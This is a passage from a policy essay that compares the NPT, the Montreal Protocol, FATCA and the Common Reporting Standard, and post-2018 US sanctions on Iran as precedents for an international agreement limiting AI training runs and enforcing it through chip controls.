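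NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a text for the third time running. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February. An official of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes it to a single regional dispute, over Iran, and the 2015 and 2022 deadlocks to other regional questions. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament,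 non-proliferation and peaceful use, the treaty's three areas.

Experts told reporters that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would continue, but with less legitimacy. So far, resentment has done more to stop members agreeing on anything new than to make them leave. Only North Korea has announced a withdrawal in 56 years. Members can tolerate this deadlock because the treaty's central rule, no new nuclear states, never needs revising. A limit on AI training would need regular revision as algorithms improve, so a similar deadlock would do more damage to an AI agreement.

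### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 a British team reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. Members later added more chemicals and shortened the deadlines, according to the OECD.

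The United States pushed hard for the treaty, and some members of Congress wanted to restrict imports from countries that refused to act. In the end, the treaty itself included a trade penalty.

#### How the trade restrictions worked

The original terms are in UNEP's *Article 4*, on the website of the UN Environment Programme:

1. Within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties.
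2. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties.
3. Members would list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those too. A member that objected to the list in time did not have to apply it.

A non-party could avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it submitted data and the members found that it was meeting the limits. The amended article, also published by UNEP, treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A government that accepted the easy limits but refused the later ones therefore could not keep all its trade.

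Provisions like these are common. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), a guide to environmental treaties, describes two usual approaches to non-parties. One is to restrict trade with them, exempting those that conform. The other is to require members to encourage them to join.

Under the chemicals agreement, which followed the consent design, each member restricted its own trade and no government gave orders to another country's companies. An AI agreement could also copy the exemption for non-members that comply. This would suit Taiwan, which probably could not ratify the agreement but could submit its data centres to inspection and be treated as complying.

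#### Money for developing countries

Developing countries had done little to deplete the ozone layer, and they wanted refrigerators, which used the chemicals the Montreal Protocol restricted. The Protocol gave them ten more years to meet its limits, and in 1990 its members created a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer countries, to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held back from the original terms.

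Roughly ten years after the Protocol began, Duval wrote in a legal study that it was still unclear whether a country that failed to pay its contribution to the fund was in breach, and what developing countries could do to force payment. An AI agreement that promised chips or computing power to developing countries would face the same problem, because it is easier to cut off a state that breaks a limit than to make a rich one deliver aid.

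#### How much credit the restrictions deserve

By 2009 every state had ratified the treaty, according to the WTO. There are good reasons to give the trade penalties for staying out only part of the credit, although defenders of such penalties often cite this case because the treaty included them from the start.

- **The fund arrived almost at the same time.** Members had to ban imports from non-parties by the start of 1990, and created the fund that June. China and India joined after both. Nobody can say which mattered more to them, and their earlier refusals had centred on cost.
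- **The negotiators did not agree on what the restrictions were for.** According to Brack, who studied trade under the Protocol, some of them saw wide participation as the main aim. Others saw it as a side-effect of stopping factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.
- **The limits were not very expensive.** A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more in avoided skin cancer than it spent, even if it acted alone. In the terms used by Downs and colleagues, this was a fairly shallow commitment for the country that pressed for it.

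DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes the protocol as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular", a warning against copying it without checking that the circumstances match. The protocol's trade restrictions probably removed any profit from staying out, for instance for a country that hoped to host CFC factories or export refrigerators. They were never tested against a large country determined to refuse, because the countries most likely to refuse received money.

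Compliance lasted but was imperfect. Some members failed to report data, and several former Soviet states missed their deadlines in the 1990s and received help along with warnings. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had started to rise again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon after the reports. Air samples exposed this breach without factory inspections, but they cannot detect a secret training run.

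Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States had to meet the same phase-out dates as other rich countries. This made it hard to portray the Protocol as an American tool for holding back foreign industry, which helps explain why its trade penalty caused so little resentment.

### American tax reporting and the Common Reporting Standard

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 is the clearest case of the United States applying pressure before any shared rule existed. Congress passed it after a scandal in which the Swiss bank UBS had helped rich Americans hide money, which Shepsman's law article treats as part of the background to the American campaign. The act requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts. If a bank refuses, payers in the United States withhold 30 per cent of certain payments to it, according to Wikipedia's *Foreign Account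 Tax Compliance Act*.

A Luxembourg bank that receives $200 million a year in American dividends and interest could lose up to $60 million a year by refusing to report, probably much more than it earns from its American customers. The threat works much like the one behind the foreign direct product rule.

Reporting was illegal in countries that protected bank secrecy, so the United States negotiated agreements with governments. Under the usual model, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data on. More than a hundred governments eventually agreed to such arrangements, and each used its own law to carry out terms that American law had set.

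#### From American demand to shared standard

The European Union had been trying for years to get its members to exchange bank data. Austria and Luxembourg had an opt-out, and because EU tax decisions need unanimity, they were able to veto a directive to end it six times in a row between 2009 and 2012, as Hakelberg recounts in *How the United States Shapes Global Rules against Tax Evasion and Avoidance*.

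FATCA broke this deadlock. Once the two countries were ready to give account data to Washington, they had no good reason to refuse it to their neighbours. EU law also required a member that cooperated more closely with an outside country to offer the same cooperation to other members that wanted it. Luxembourg dropped its opposition in 2013. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities automatically send one another details of accounts held by foreign residents.

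European governments were active in the G20 and the OECD at the time, but Vermeiren and Lips (2016) conclude that the United States led both bodies to accept automatic exchange. The 2008 financial crisis also helped, because governments with large deficits wanted the revenue and voters had little sympathy for tax havens. In the subtitle of *Automatic Exchange of Information as the new global standard*, Meinzer (2017) asked whether offshore tax evasion had come to an end.

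#### The missing member

Over 100 jurisdictions have adopted the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), according to *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review. The United States has refused, and a report by its Government Accountability Office did not recommend joining. The US government had promised its partners comparable data about their residents' American accounts, but had not provided it as of 2017. Tax Justice Network's *Loophole USA* (2015) calls the standard a potentially giant step forward and criticises the gap the United States leaves in it.

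This case is difficult for critics of American enforcement to explain, because over a hundred governments took part even though the enforcer exempted itself and many people noticed. Coercion also led to consent, as Hurd thought it sometimes could.

But countries still benefited from joining. When France and Luxembourg exchange account data, France collects more tax, whether or not the United States joins. Some evaders escape because the United States is absent, but the rest of the system still works. A training limit would be different, because if the United States kept training larger models, other countries would still face most of the danger they had joined to avoid.

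### Sanctions on Iran after 2018

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the EU as coordinator. The United States left in May 2018 and then restored its sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which penalize companies in third countries for dealing with Iran.

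European governments, which had negotiated the agreement themselves, objected strongly. European companies left Iran anyway, despite the EU's blocking statute. The governments then tried to set up a way to trade with Iran that the United States could not block.

#### Why INSTEX failed

Germany, France and Britain set up the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) in January 2019. The scheme worked like barter. For example, a French company that owed money for Iranian goods would pay a German company that had sold medicine to Iran. An Iranian counterpart would match payments in the same way within Iran, so no money would move between Europe and Iran and no bank would have to risk its American business.

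For INSTEX, the Iran trade mechanism, to work, Europe had to buy something from Iran. Its main purchase was oil, and in May 2019 the Trump administration ended the waivers that had allowed these purchases. European purchases stopped, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden later joined INSTEX as shareholders, according to a statement in the UK government's *Iran and INSTEX*, and Spain followed.

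INSTEX completed only one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medicine. EU trade with Iran had been worth roughly €20 billion in 2017. INSTEX's ten shareholders voted to close the company in March 2023.

Europe and Iran blame each other for the channel's failure. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) claims that European exporters wanted to use the channel and that Iran blocked every later proposal for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper. The two accounts are largely compatible. Iran's refusals explain why there was no second sale. Tehran saw little value in the channel because it wanted oil revenue, which ten European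 governments together could not restore against American sanctions.

American pressure therefore had its intended effect on companies, but it did not keep Iran within the nuclear limits. Iran respected them for about a year after the United States left the deal, then exceeded them in stages from mid-2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The Trump administration had also made demands about missiles and Iran's regional allies, so Iran could not end the pressure just by obeying the nuclear limits.

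A reviewer in the ISSF roundtable on Miller's later work saw Trump's decision as evidence of how tempting it is to break commitments made by a president of the other party.

#### Europe's change of position in 2026

Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and in August the United States announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to isolate Iran economically. The EU welcomed additional economic pressure, "including through the US led Operation Economic Outcast", in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

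Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the EU had "officially joined" the campaign, The New Region reported. According to Euronews' *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (2026), Brussels had only endorsed it. An Iranian spokesman accused the EU of surrendering its sovereignty and its own laws to "American coercion", and pointed out that the EU's blocking statute is still in force (Chouiref, *Iran says EU ‘surrendering sovereignty’ by backing US sanctions*, 2026).

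The EU had its own reasons. It had listed Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in February, according to the Council of the EU's *Sanctions against Iran*, and it wanted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz to resume. Washington's sanctions opposed a policy that Europe supported in 2018, but served a purpose that Europe largely shared in 2026. Washington claimed the same legal authority over European companies in both years. This suggests that European governments care more about the purpose of American pressure than their statements about jurisdiction imply, although they may also have felt less able to refuse during a war.

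#### Who still resists, and what enforcement takes

China buys nearly 90 per cent of Iran's crude exports, according to *China Warns US Over Iran Sanctions, Pledges To Protect Economic Interests* (Shrivastav, 2026). *FM spokesperson responds to Rubio’s threat to impose secondary sanctions* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry forbade anyone to recognise or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners. The ministry issued the order under the 2021 rules, which China could also use against a chip cut-off. Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered that companies that ignored sanctions would face secondary sanctions.

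In September the president signed a law that authorises tariffs of up to 100 per cent on some countries that import Russian oil or gas. China's commerce ministry responded that it firmly opposes both unilateral sanctions without UN authorisation and secondary sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China opposes "secondary sanctions," urges U.S. to maintain stable trade ties* (2026).

Even where companies generally obey, the United States has had to keep adding targets:

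- On 5 October the Treasury warned foreign banks that it could sanction them without notice for dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks. It had already acted against a bank in the UAE and one in Turkey, according to The Korea Times' *US warns foreign financial institutions not to do business with Iran* (2026). A bank could lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs for payments in dollars, as Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026) explains.
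- Later that month it sanctioned a Greek and Panamanian law firm that had allegedly set up shell companies for Iranian tankers. It also opened an inquiry into a Greek bank and questioned six other European banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *US sanctions Greek law firm over alleged Iran oil links* (2026).
- On 23 November it sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and managers. Their networks used thousands of front companies, mostly in Dubai and Hong Kong, according to the Treasury statement in Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks* (2026).

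This record fits well with Hurd's prediction that an enforcer who relies on coercion must spend heavily on surveillance. Eight years after the sanctions returned, large banks still avoid Iran, but small intermediaries with little US business keep the trade going. Smuggled chips already travel through similar networks. The war and the American blockade of Iran's ports now make it impossible to isolate the sanctions' effect.

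### What separates the cases with wide participation

Whether economic pressure comes before or after an agreement matters less than critics of American enforcement might expect. FATCA came before any agreement and still led to one. The enforcer also didn't have to accept the same limits as everyone else. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and never joined the Common Reporting Standard, yet both regimes are among the three that were widely accepted, so unequal treatment alone was not enough to keep states away.

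All three regimes offered governments an achievable way to avoid the penalty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state could meet the limits even without joining. Under FATCA, it could let its banks report. A country that wanted American aid could give up its enrichment plant. Iran had no comparable choice, because it was already meeting the nuclear limits when the United States reimposed sanctions. European companies could avoid the penalty by leaving Iran, and most did.

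Members also gained benefits that did not depend on Washington's goodwill. Tax authorities received data from one another, and developing countries got money to replace CFCs. Most NPT members could expect their neighbours not to acquire nuclear weapons. European governments gained nothing from the sanctions on Iran in 2018, and they lost trade and an agreement they valued.

The rival power's attitude probably mattered as well. The Soviet Union helped to write the NPT, and China took part in both the Montreal Protocol and the Common Reporting Standard. But China became the main customer for the Iranian oil that others would not buy, and one large buyer was enough to keep Iran selling oil.

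There are only four cases, and the helpful features tend to occur together, so nobody can work out how much each feature contributed. The Montreal Protocol had nearly all of these features and is the only one of the four regimes that every state joined.

### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Chip controls would withhold a physical product, like the bans on nuclear technology and CFCs. They would also let the United States reach foreign companies through something those companies need from it, as FATCA and the Iran sanctions do. But four differences make these precedents less reassuring for both sides.

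**Members of an AI agreement would give up more.** Most states that signed the NPT had no plans for a bomb, and most countries could replace CFCs without much loss, but there is no comparable substitute for a more capable AI model. The NPT could also offer reactors to states that gave up weapons, because inspectors can usually tell civilian use from military use. An AI agreement would find a similar trade harder to offer, because a single large training run may produce both a useful product and a dangerous one.

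Miller finds that threats deter countries that need American trade or protection. South Korea and Taiwan fit that description, and the UAE partly does. China, the main target, does not. It has no American security guarantee to lose, is building its own chip industry, and can restrict rare earths in reply. On Miller's evidence, the chip threat should work best on countries that are unlikely to break a training limit soon. A more hopeful reading is that the threat could still work on China because it needs better chips than it can make, whereas Iran and North Korea never needed anything that Washington controlled so tightly.

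**Other governments share the leverage over chips.** FATCA applies to payments leaving the United States, and the Iran sanctions threaten access to accounts at New York banks, so Washington needs no foreign government's help to enforce either. Chip enforcement also depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC. European governments had nothing of comparable value to withhold over Iran or tax. Allies therefore have a better chance of getting a vote than they had in either case, and the quiet obedience of European banks is a poor guide to how the Dutch government would behave.

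US leverage over chips may not last long enough. The threat of losing access to dollars was as useful in 2026 as in 2010, but the threat of cutting off China's chips may weaken after about 2030. The NPT and the Montreal Protocol could wait for reluctant states to join, and China's 24 years outside the NPT did not ruin it. An AI agreement that China joined only in the 2050s would be too late to serve its purpose.

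The Montreal Protocol lets members vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. A change needs a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, and it binds every member without new ratifications. Members brought CFC deadlines forward several times this way as substitutes became cheaper. An AI agreement could use the same rule to lower a training limit quickly, but members would give up more with each vote, whereas ozone cuts had usually become easier by the time members voted on them.
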